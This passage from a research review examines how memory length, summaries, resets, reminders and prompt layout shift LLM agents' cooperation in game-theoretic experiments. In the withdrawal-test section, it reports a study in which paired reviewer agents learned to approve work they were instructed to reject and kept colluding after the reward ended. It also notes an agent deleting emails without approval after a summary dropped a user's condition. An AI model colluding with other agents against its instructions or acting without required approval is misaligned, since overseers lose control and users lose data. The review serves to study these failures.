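| Cooperation rate (%) | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented + 2 real |
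|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

The last two columns differ, so length alone can't explain the decline, and what the record contains must matter. The invented record also raised cooperation above the level with two real rounds for all five models, so a long memory isn't harmful in itself. These models cooperated more when shown a long record of cooperation and less when shown a long record of defection. The invented rounds removed evidence of defection and also gave each player false evidence of a reliable partner. The benefit mostly disappeared when half of the record was real. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 11.6% of decisions and Gemma in 10.6%.

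A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but 3.1% of the time when they mixed full cooperation with full defection in roughly the proportions of actual play.

The researchers also counted words in the models' written reasoning to learn how the models used the record. GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", with 80 rounds visible than with two. Defensive words, such as "risk" and "betray", also became slightly rarer. So the models seem to have stopped planning for future cooperation without becoming more openly suspicious. But word counts can't establish the cause, because a model about to defect for some other reason would also write less about cooperating.

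Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reasoning directly. They collected 1,751 examples in which models playing the Public Goods Game had reasoned about the future, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the Public Goods Game, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. The training examples included neither of the last two games. The cooperative action was called A0 in training and A3 in the Traveler's Dilemma, so the model hadn't simply learned to output one label.

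It is less clear whether the fine-tuning repaired the effect of memory. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the action chosen, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The fine-tuned model also cooperated more at every history length they report. In the Trust Game, its cooperation rate with just two rounds visible rose from 37.8% to 92.1%. The original model's rate had fallen only 3 points between two rounds and 80, so most of the gain was unrelated to long histories. The experiment shows that training can make a model cooperate steadily despite a long history, but it can't show that a loss of forward-looking reasoning caused the original decline.

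A further test removed written reasoning by prompting the models to output only their action. With 80 rounds visible, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in four. The largest change was in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% with reasoning to 100% without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning often amplifies the decline in cooperation, perhaps because models use it to list past defections.

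But the decline doesn't require written reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B answered without it, its cooperation rate in the Trust Game still fell from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with 80. Some of these results are also hard to explain as effects of memory. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time in the Public Goods Game when it saw three rounds of history, but never contributed at the other eight history lengths. Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B also behaved oddly at three rounds in other games, so something else about that condition may have differed.

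Finally, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different memories and had them play each other. In the Trust Game, the copy that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than the copy that saw two in every case. With Llama-4-Scout, the long-memory copy cooperated 4.2% of the time and the short-memory copy 32.3%. The rate was about 45% when both copies had the short memory, so one player's long memory affected both players.

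This didn't happen in every group. When two long-memory copies of Llama-4-Scout joined one short-memory copy in the Public Goods Game, the group cooperated 90% of the time. Groups of three short-memory copies cooperated 83% of the time, and groups of three long-memory copies did so 46% of the time.

### Whether training creates the effect

Longer histories can make a model less cooperative, and this effect could arise at different stages of training. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compared three versions of each of seven small models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version had only learned to continue text. The fine-tuned version had also trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the aligned version had then trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds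 or the last 40.

Across the six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned models and 11 for aligned ones. The decline was larger after post-training in every family but InternLM2, one of seven, where the base model lost 7.6 points and the aligned version lost 2.8. Most of the average difference appeared at the fine-tuning stage. Moving from the fine-tuned to the aligned version added 2.8 points to the decline, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

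Liu and colleagues describe this as post-training amplifying the memory curse. But the base versions of some models may not have been responding to the game's payoffs. With 40 rounds visible in the Public Goods Game, the base version of SmolLM2 contributed more than 99% of the time at all four levels of return on contributions, and Zephyr's contributed about 48% of the time at all four. A model whose choices don't depend on the payoffs probably doesn't respond much to its partner's record either. Post-training may have taught such models to respond to the game, including to past defections. This can't fully explain the result, because the base versions of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade did become less cooperative with a longer history.

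In these games, each version also created its own history. A slightly less cooperative model adds more defections to the record and then reacts to them. To separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of the history, Liu and colleagues saved records from earlier Public Goods games and gave the same ones to the fine-tuned and aligned versions, sometimes hiding the record and leaving only the rules. When they told the models the game would probably continue, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points for the fine-tuned models and 22 for the aligned ones. When they told the models it was the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12.

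The last-round result is more surprising. Keeping one's money in the last round always earns more, whatever happened before, so a player who only wanted to earn the most would ignore the record. On average, the models still responded to it, which suggests that their reaction to past behavior is not based entirely on calculations about the future. However, the results varied a lot between model families, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected the models' choices.

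Which of two versions of a model cooperates more can also depend on whether they see past rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if one player volunteers, but each player would rather someone else did it. Aligned models volunteered about 3 points more often than fine-tuned ones when they made a single decision, but about 7 points less often in repeated play with 40 rounds visible. The difference shifted in the same direction in all seven model families. A developer who wanted the version that volunteers more, and tested only single decisions, would have picked the wrong one for repeated play.

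### Memory in a moving population

In the experiments described so far, agents couldn't leave a bad partner. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) let 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, move around a two-dimensional plane. Each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with every other agent within a certain distance. At each of 500 steps, it chose whether to cooperate and where to go. Its prompt contained a personality, written as scores on the five traits that psychologists commonly use, and a record of between zero and three of its most recent encounters with each neighbor.

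| Encounters remembered per neighbor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate with personalities | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Cooperation rate without personalities | 96% | 83% | 75% | 51% |

With no memory, the agents gathered into large, stable clusters of cooperators and had about 18 neighbors each on average. With one remembered encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing. With three, the agents scattered, averaging between two and three neighbors, and defected even though they could move away from defectors.

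Agents without memory cooperated most here and least in *The Memory Curse*, but "no memory" meant different things in the two studies. In the moving population, even agents with no record could see whether each neighbor was currently cooperating, which is close to seeing one past round. Comparing history lengths across studies therefore requires knowing what else the prompt contained.

Removing the personalities made the effect of memory much smaller. Going from zero to three remembered encounters lowered cooperation by 82 points with personalities and 45 without, although the model was the same. Hishiki and colleagues think the few agents with suspicious or disagreeable personalities created distrust, which memory then preserved. Personality scores are part of the scaffold, so one part of the scaffold changed how strongly another affected the result. An earlier version of the study also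 included Google's smaller Gemma 3 model, but the researchers have withdrawn those experiments pending further validation, so the study can't currently show how the effect differs between models.

They also measured the emotional tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, and found that it became more negative as memory grew. Because this was already true in the first 30 steps, they infer that the negative reading comes from the model, not from the later collapse. But a memory of three encounters can fill up within three steps, which weakens the inference because it leaves plenty of time for real defections to accumulate before step 30.

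### Erasing the record

If a record of defections lowers cooperation, deleting it might restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. At round 14, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

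Cooperation didn't recover when Monoli and colleagues removed parts of the record. It fell by 5.1 points after they deleted the defections, by 4.4 when three rounds of the record remained and by 7.0 when seven did. They conclude that by round 14 the agents were already locked into retaliation. But cooperation also fell by 5.4 points when the record was left alone, so the deletions don't explain the decline. Half of the agents also never received a history, so there was nothing to delete for them. Among those that did, cooperation fell by 10.0 points with the record left alone and by only 4.2 with the defections deleted, so deleting the defections may have helped slightly.

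The result is hard to apply to partners more willing to cooperate, because this opponent kept defecting after round 14. Against such an opponent, each cooperative move earns 0 points instead of the 1 point for defecting, so going back to cooperating would have been a mistake.

Some agents wrote a reflection after each round, and the scaffold kept feeding these reflections back to them after the experimenters had changed the record. Their cooperation fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for agents that wrote none. When the experimenters deleted the defections and the prompt contained no reflections, cooperation fell by less than 1 point. An agent can evidently keep reacting to events that are no longer in its record if its own reflections still describe them. A developer who clears the record after a dispute should therefore check what else the scaffold has saved.

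### One rate for each history length

These experiments give some support both to measuring the bare model and to measuring the full scaffolded system. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B is more cooperative than Mistral-7B by 55 points when two rounds of history are visible, but Mistral-7B leads by 27 points when 80 are visible. This is a measured interaction effect, so neither model can be called more cooperative without specifying the history length.

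People who favor testing the bare model can cite the ten combinations that stayed cooperative at every history length from two rounds up. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Public Goods Game looks like a property of that model in that game, at least when its partners are copies of itself and the prompt tells it to think about the long run. The same model cooperated only 7% of the time in the Trust Game with the same 80 rounds visible, so it isn't cooperative in general. They can also cite Mistral, whose behavior changed after fine-tuning while the rules and history length stayed the same. A model's weights therefore determine at least part of how strongly it reacts to its history, and a developer can measure that reaction before release.

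A realist can reply that Llama-3.3-70B went from 7% to 97% in the Trust Game without any change to its weights. A product's owner decides how much history its agents see, often to save money, and may never consider how this affects cooperation. There is also no neutral history length for testing. Most of these models look selfish when they see no history, they often look generous when they see one or two rounds, and many look selfish again when they see 80.

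It is probably best to measure cooperation at several history lengths instead of reporting a single rate. A result such as "cooperates in 93% of decisions with two rounds visible and 7% with 80" is true of the model and also useful to someone choosing a scaffold. Testing at only one short length can miss a collapse in cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues, whose models were mostly stronger, found that the number of rounds shown made little difference in repeated games, but their games lasted only about five rounds on average, too few to produce a long record.

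Applying the existing curves to current products is risky because the models tested were mostly small or open, and the commercial ones were mostly cheaper or older versions. A stronger model might give less weight to an old defection, or reason its way to retaliation more reliably. In most of the experiments, the partner was another copy of the same model, so both players had the same weaknesses. If a model is slow to forgive, two copies can keep retaliating against each other when a more forgiving partner would have stopped.

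The experimenters also supplied complete and accurate lists of moves, whereas long-running products usually shorten the history into a summary. A summary such as "mostly cooperative so far" might have the same effect as the 78 invented rounds, and one such as "this partner defects" might do as much damage in a single line as the full record. Neither summary corresponds to a history length on the curve.

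## Experiments with reminders, resets and other stabilizers

Memory summaries are one of several supports that can change a cooperation rate without changing the model's weights. The table lists six. Researchers have tested some of these effects in social dilemmas and others only in chat or coding tasks, and the rest are inferred from how the software works.

| Support | How it could change the cooperation rate | Evidence |
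|---|---|---|
| Summary of past events | Leaves out a rare defection, or a rule against taking too much | Tested for rules in chat and coding tasks; inferred for defections |
| Reset | Erases grudges, and trust as well | Inferred for grudges; tested for a shared bad habit |
| Examples from early in the run | Pull later behavior back toward the start | Simulated for stability; inferred for cooperation |
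| Routing work to stable agents | Gives some agents more of the decisions | Simulated for stability; inferred for cooperation |
| Reminder about the group | States the desired answer | Tested in a shared fishery |
| Partners that always cooperate | Set an example and make cooperating look safer | Tested in a Public Goods Game |

An operator can add cooperative partners to a group for the same reason, much as one might appoint a safety lead in a team of agents, although these partners aren't strictly part of a scaffold.

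### Summaries

If a partner defects once in forty rounds, a summary of a few sentences could easily leave that round out, and the agent reading it would have no reason to retaliate. The cooperation rate would go up, as it did when Liu and colleagues replaced most of a record with invented cooperation.

Summaries can also lose instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well they preserve "side constraints", a user's standing conditions on how a task should proceed. In one example, the summary drops such a condition and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. On real coding sessions, no method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction drops instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary could therefore also lower cooperation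 if it kept the task but dropped an instruction such as "Don't draw more than your share".

According to the same paper, compaction tends to keep what the agent can read again from disk. If the same is true in games, a partner's moves would probably survive compaction wherever the game keeps a public ledger, but a promise made in conversation might not.

After an agent's context is compacted, later calls to the model contain only the compacted text (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026), so anything the summary leaves out is lost for the rest of the session. Context is compacted many times in a long run, and a fact with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Lam, Li and colleagues argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) that repeated summarizing can also distort the facts that survive, though their account is conceptual, not experimental.

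Telling the summarizer to favor rare events would preserve the single defection, but one bad round in forty might then take up half of the summary. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) tested memory rules for groups of agents and found that neither rarity nor relevance was a safe default. Favoring rare facts helped only where those facts supported the right answer. The model that made the group's decision also gave extra weight to facts labeled as coming from many agents. A complaint about one player could therefore gain weight if four others merely repeated it.

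Summaries may also favor the start of a run. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared model-written summaries of product reviews and news interviews with different parts of the source text. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. A partner who cooperated at first and then turned selfish would look slightly better in such a summary than in the full record, but the gap is so small that the effect is probably minor.

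### Resets

A reset can raise cooperation without any change in how the agents decide. Suppose two agents cooperate until either one defects by mistake, and then both defect for good. Each errs in 1% of rounds. The chance that neither errs in a given round is *q* = 0.99² = 0.9801. Both agents intend to cooperate in round 1 for certain, in round 2 with probability *q*, in round 3 with probability *q*², and so on. Averaged over *n* rounds, the share of rounds in which both still intend to cooperate is

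(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹) / *n* = (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (*n*(1 − *q*))

For a run of 100 rounds, this is (1 − 0.134) / 1.99, or about 44%. Suppose the scaffold wipes both agents' memories every 20 rounds. Each block of 20 starts afresh, so *n* is 20 and the share is (1 − 0.669) / 0.398, or about 83%. Resets every 10 rounds would raise it to 92%. The agents follow the same unforgiving rule with or without resets, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the pair with resets was much more forgiving.

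The gain depends on wiping both memories at the same moment. If the scaffold resets the agents at different times, the one with the fresh memory cooperates once, sees its partner defect and goes back to defecting. The share of rounds in which both intend to cooperate then stays at about 44%, however often the resets occur. With resets every 20 rounds, this share is 39 points lower than when both agents are reset together, so reporting only the reset interval omits a detail that affects the result.

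Resets can also lower cooperation. Most models in Liu and colleagues' games defected when they had no record of past rounds, so a reset without a handoff note might undo cooperation that took many rounds to build.

This example is a calculation, so it doesn't show how often real models keep retaliating like this. The mid-game deletions by Monoli and colleagues don't show it either, because the opponent in those games always defected.

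### Early examples and routing

Rath compared three stabilizers in simulated office work, such as financial analysis and compliance checks. In memory consolidation, a summarizing agent reviews the past 100 interactions every 50 turns and prunes what seems irrelevant. Drift-aware routing sends more work to agents that have stayed stable and resets those that have drifted. Behavioral anchoring puts examples from the start of the run in the prompt and adds more as drift increases.

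Rath scored the results on an index that combines twelve measures, including how similar an agent's outputs are over time, which tools it chooses and how often agents agree. A score of 1 means perfect stability. Each condition covered 50 simulated workflows.

| Stabilizer | Index at the start | After 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Memory consolidation | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Drift-aware routing | 0.94 | 0.84 |
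| Behavioral anchoring | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.89 |

By Rath's calculation, the three together reduced drift by 81.5%, while adding 23% to the computing cost.

These numbers are weak evidence about real agents. Rath modeled the agents' behavior and generated the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters, so the benefits depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents drift and recover. The index also favors anchoring, because it compares later behavior with the first 20 interactions, and anchoring shows agents examples from that same period.

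An agent can be stable without being cooperative, for instance by defecting in every round. Examples from early rounds should raise the cooperation rate of a group that starts out generous and deteriorates, but they should hold back a group that starts out selfish and slowly learns to cooperate. Rath's simulation tested neither case.

Routing could raise a cooperation rate without affecting any agent's behavior. Suppose eight agents cooperate 90% of the time and two have drifted down to 10%. If all ten make equally many decisions, the group's rate is 74%. If a router gives the eight 95% of the decisions, the rate is 86%. The system's customer does get more cooperation, but the 86% is a biased estimate of how the model behaves over a long run, because most of the sampled decisions come from agents that didn't drift. A router that selected only for stability could also favor steady defectors,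 which would lower the rate.

### Reminders

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known test of a reminder in a social dilemma. In one scenario of its simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

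Because the fish double, the group can catch up to half of the stock without shrinking it. If the lake holds *h* tons and the group catches *x*, the stock recovers when 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*, so *x* can be at most *h*/2. For a full lake, the limit is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested couldn't sustain this fishery or two equivalent scenarios, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories on a river. Even GPT-4o, the best of them, lasted all 12 months in only 53% of runs. The researchers then added a statement to each agent's memory, based on the moral test "What if everybody does that?" The statement gave a specific amount and warned that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than that. Average survival time rose by 4 months.

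This reminder combines a moral idea with the answer to a calculation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition, and its results suggest that the calculation accounted for much of the reminder's effect.

| Model | Months survived without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
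| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

Without the reminder, the five GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. That is a perfectly equal split of all the fish, and agents that wanted to be fair but overlooked the regrowth might do exactly this. (Selfishness may have played a part too. In a mixed group, one GPT-4o-mini agent explained its 20 tons by saying that it had hoped to get ahead.)

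The GPT-4o results are a clearer sign. Its agents survived all 12 months in both conditions, but the average catch per agent rose from 71 tons without the reminder to 116 with it, out of a possible 120. Telling the agents the exact limit could explain the increase if they had been fishing too cautiously, whereas a plea for restraint shouldn't make them catch more.

Two other replications separated the effect of the number from that of the moral idea more directly. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested recent small models and found that most of the improvement came from the numerical instructions, and that prompts with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, varied how abstract the reminder was. Older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones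 coped better when the limit was only implied.

So survival with the reminder is weak evidence of whether a model would work out the limit by itself, or care about it. It does show whether the model stays within a limit it has been given, and Llama-2-13B didn't. That is useful to know about a product whose scaffold always supplies the limit. The reminder also changes how models compare, since GPT-4o-mini looks as bad as Llama-2-13B without it but does as well as GPT-4-turbo with it.

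Reminders can also restate the original goal to counter drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this with three small or mid-sized open models that played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, they measured how far the model's probabilities for its next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for sticking to the customer's goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The responses' average rating from another model, used as a judge, rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

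To estimate where drift would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = *a* + *b* × (current divergence)

The change is zero when the divergence equals −*a*/*b*. They report that reminders consistently lowered this level, but in their estimates it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model and rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. They also interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back toward its goal. But scores that vary at random around a fixed average would also produce a *b* of about −1, and three of their six estimates of *b* are within 0.05 of that.

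The data do indicate that divergence didn't keep growing in these short conversations. In Rath's simulation, drift accelerated over hundreds of interactions. The two results don't strictly conflict, since one covers real models for a few turns and the other covers simulated agents for much longer. But neither establishes that a real agent's drift levels off after a week.

### Partners that always cooperate

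Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried to stabilize cooperation by changing who an agent plays with. Ten agents played ten rounds of a Public Goods Game. The software tripled all contributions and split them equally, so a contributor got back only 0.3 tokens for each token given. In some groups, one or two of the ten were bots programmed to always contribute everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

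Without bots, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined, by 3.1 percentage points per round in the baseline case of Hu and colleagues' statistical model. One bot in ten reduced the decline to about 0.2 points per round. With two, contributions rose by about 1.2 points per round. These figures exclude the bots' own contributions, since one bot that always gives 100% would raise the average of a group that otherwise gives 50% to 55%. Showing everyone's individual contributions had about as much effect as one bot.

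To test whether the change would last, the researchers added an eleventh round. They told each agent that it was now playing a single game with nine strangers, and removed the bots and the record of contributions. The agent kept only its last written summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with bots contributed no more than the others, within statistical error. An agent's underlying model predicted its contribution better than its group's history did. Gemini remained generous, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

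The one exception was that GPT-4.1 agents gave about 2 more tokens out of 10 if they had previously played with two bots and with everyone's contributions visible. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the agents acting cooperative for strategic reasons and continuing to do so after they were no longer observed. It may also be a chance result, since they tested many combinations.

Their claim that the bots also encouraged free-riding is less convincing. They split each agent's contribution into the average the others actually gave, the agent's error in predicting that average, and the difference between its contribution and its prediction. With two bots present, both the error and the difference became more negative, which they read as pessimism and a weaker willingness to cooperate. But the bots' own contributions raise the others' average. If seven agents give 50% and two bots give 100%,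 the average is 61%. An agent that kept giving 50%, as it would have without the bots, would be 11 points below the average, and the method would count those 11 points as pessimism or free-riding. Some of the apparent pessimism and free-riding may therefore result from the higher average.

### Removing the support mid-run

The eleventh round in Hu and colleagues' experiment resembles a withdrawal test, in which the experimenter removes a stabilizer partway through a run to see whether cooperation persists. But that round removed the bots, the familiar partners and the record of contributions at once, and it turned a repeated game into a one-shot game. A cleaner test would remove only the stabilizer and include two comparison groups, one that keeps it to the end and one that never has it.

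If cooperation persists after the experimenter withdraws a daily reminder, a control group that never had the reminder can show whether it was needed. If the control group cooperates just as much, the reminder was unnecessary. If it does badly, the reminder was needed at first, and something else now sustains the cooperation. The weights haven't changed during the run, so the cause must be what the agents read or how their partners behave. A long record of cooperation might be enough, which the experimenter could test by wiping that record as well.

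If cooperation collapses after the reminder is removed, the agents still depended on it, and an operator should expect trouble whenever it fails. The collapse doesn't prove that the model is selfish. Agents in GovSim might overfish without the reminder because they can't calculate the limit, which an experimenter could check by asking them for it before each catch. A collapse after agents lose their memory is even harder to interpret, because they can't return favors without a record of them.

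Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a well-controlled test of this kind on an unwanted form of cooperation. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and learned from a reward to accept work that their instructions required them to reject. Cahyono saved each pair's history once the habit had formed, then resumed it under different conditions. When told that the reward had stopped, pairs of the three models still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. When Cahyono wiped both memories as well, the figure was zero for all three. The agents' memory had therefore sustained the habit after the reward ended. Wiping only one agent's memory ended the joint habit, but its partner often went on accepting unverified work.

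Cahyono followed most pairs for only five episodes after the change, and a short follow-up can make cooperation look more durable than it is. If the two unforgiving agents from the earlier example were no longer reset, there would still be an 82% chance that neither had erred ten rounds after the last reset, so most tests of that length would find that cooperation persisted. After 100 rounds, the chance would be 13%.

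A reminder can also affect the agent after the scaffold stops sending it. If the scaffold sent it every morning for a week, the conversation may still contain seven copies, and the agent can keep following them until a summary omits them.

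## Whether scores carry over to other prompts, scaffolds and tasks

Anyone who calls a model cooperative is predicting how it will behave in untested settings. Its score should at least stay about the same when the prompt's layout changes. A useful disposition would also carry over to a new scaffold, a larger group or a real task.

### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy's prompt included a short persona of a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table, and ran each version 30 times.

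GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The same change lowered cooperation by about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a longer follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose and 23.0% with the list. The agents with the list also earned about half as many points, although both versions included the instruction to maximize their payoff.

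The follow-up also tested the models against four scripted opponents: tit for tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. The results table shows how much each model's cooperation rate changed, in percentage points, when the list or the table replaced the prose. For the scripted opponents, the figures are the average size of the change, whether up or down.

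| Model | List, playing a copy | Table, playing a copy | List, scripted opponents | Table, scripted opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 27.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 31.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

The three versions differ in wording as well as layout. The prose mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, while the list gives it a separate line. This difference can't fully explain GPT-5.2's results, because the table uses the same four phrases as the list and adds only labels such as "Goal" and "Style", yet the model cooperated about 97% of the time with the table. Gemini reacted to the list and the table alike. No single layout produces the most cooperation in every model, so researchers can't correct for layout by adding a fixed number of points to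 the scores.

GPT-5.2's 97% with the table is also misleading about how it treats other partners. Against the opponent that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with that opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest possible gap. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table. Tests using only copies of the model would not have shown that it exploits a generous partner.

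This result is odd, though, because an agent has seen nothing of its partner's behavior before round 1. An agent that opens by defecting against a generous opponent should therefore do the same against a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 mostly didn't. The prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in more than the partner's moves. In the memory experiments, for instance, the history calls the partner "Opponent" in one kind of game and "Other agent" in the other. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between copies amplified the effect of the list for three of the four models, but some of that amplification may come from such differences in the prompts.

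### Changing the description of the game and the history

The researchers also kept the prose persona and changed how the prompt described the game. When the prompt presented the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19.3 percentage points higher than with the standard instructions. DeepSeek's rate rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the changes for Claude and Gemini were within the range of chance. A third description, which called cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points relative to the standard instructions. This description was not a neutral rewording, because it got the risks wrong when a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get 0.

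The layout of the history mattered less. The prompt showed past rounds either as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals. The largest statistically significant shift was 6.2 points, for GPT-5.2. Gemini's rate moved by up to 13.8 points, but its runs varied so much that this could be chance. These shifts are mostly small compared with the effect of showing more or fewer rounds, which Liu and colleagues measured, so it is somewhat safer to compare studies that present the same moves in different layouts. However, the test used only the prose persona, so it doesn't show whether the layout would affect an agent with the bulleted list more.

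Comparing two of the experiments also gives what looks like an unplanned test of robustness. If the fairness wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, its rate with the standard instructions can't have been above 81%. But in the persona experiment, the same model with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2% of the time. Some other detail of the set-up, perhaps one the researchers didn't think of as a variable, probably shifted the rate by at least 17 points.

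Not every rewording has such effects. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested two wordings of six games on 41 open-weight models. They scored behavior from 0, the best choice for the group, to 1, the selfish one. Scores under the two wordings differed by only 0.007 on average, even though the group in one game had eight members in the first wording and five in the second. Models that calculated their returns would have gotten different results, since a token given to the group pool returns 0.25 tokens to its giver in a group of eight and 0.4 in a group of five.

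This is good evidence that the second wording didn't make models more or less cooperative on average. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because the average effect would also be near zero if the wording made half the models more cooperative and half less.

### An audit for claims about cooperation

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a result before they draw conclusions from it. Their TRAILS checklist has 13 kinds of change to consider. Eight alter part of the simulated system, such as the model, the length of memory or who interacts with whom. The other five alter only how the prompt presents the system.

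An "Audit Card" then sets out five steps. The researcher first states the claim, then chooses which changes to test and decides whether each is relevant to the claim, meaning that it corresponds to a real difference in the situation under study. Third, before running anything, the researcher sets how large a shift would count against the claim. The researcher then reports the results and, finally, limits the claim to the conditions in which it held. A claim is "scope-limited" if a relevant change overturns the result and "implementation-sensitive" if an irrelevant one does. Ye and colleagues judge the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive.

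Ye and colleagues found that changes in wording shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate with a copy of itself by at most 7.7 points for the persona, 8.8 for the description of the game and 1.0 for the history. If we ignore the uncertainty in those estimates, they are consistent with the claim that the rate stays within 10 points whatever the wording. The claim would fail with a limit of 5 points. The 10-point claim would also fail if it covered the scripted opponents, since the bulleted list moved DeepSeek's rate against them by 10.1 points on average. Because the choice of limit can decide whether the claim holds, it makes sense to set it before seeing the results.

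Deciding which changes are relevant is harder in safety testing than in the social science that Ye and colleagues had in mind. The layout of a simulated citizen's persona corresponds to nothing in real life, so we can't learn about citizens from a result that depends on bullet points. But prompts in real AI products often use bullet points, so a safety tester should probably treat the persona's layout as relevant and report the range of scores across layouts.

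Even repeated audits of the same model can give different results. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, both papers simulated 100 GPT-5.2 agents on a social network and measured how much they interacted with like-minded agents. In the first paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened this tendency, while making them active more often had no detectable effect. In the follow-up by Ye and colleagues, more frequent activity strengthened the tendency, while showing more posts had no detectable effect. The papers used different statistical tests, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a single audit is weak evidence that future researchers can safely ignore a setting.

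### Small average effects and large individual ones

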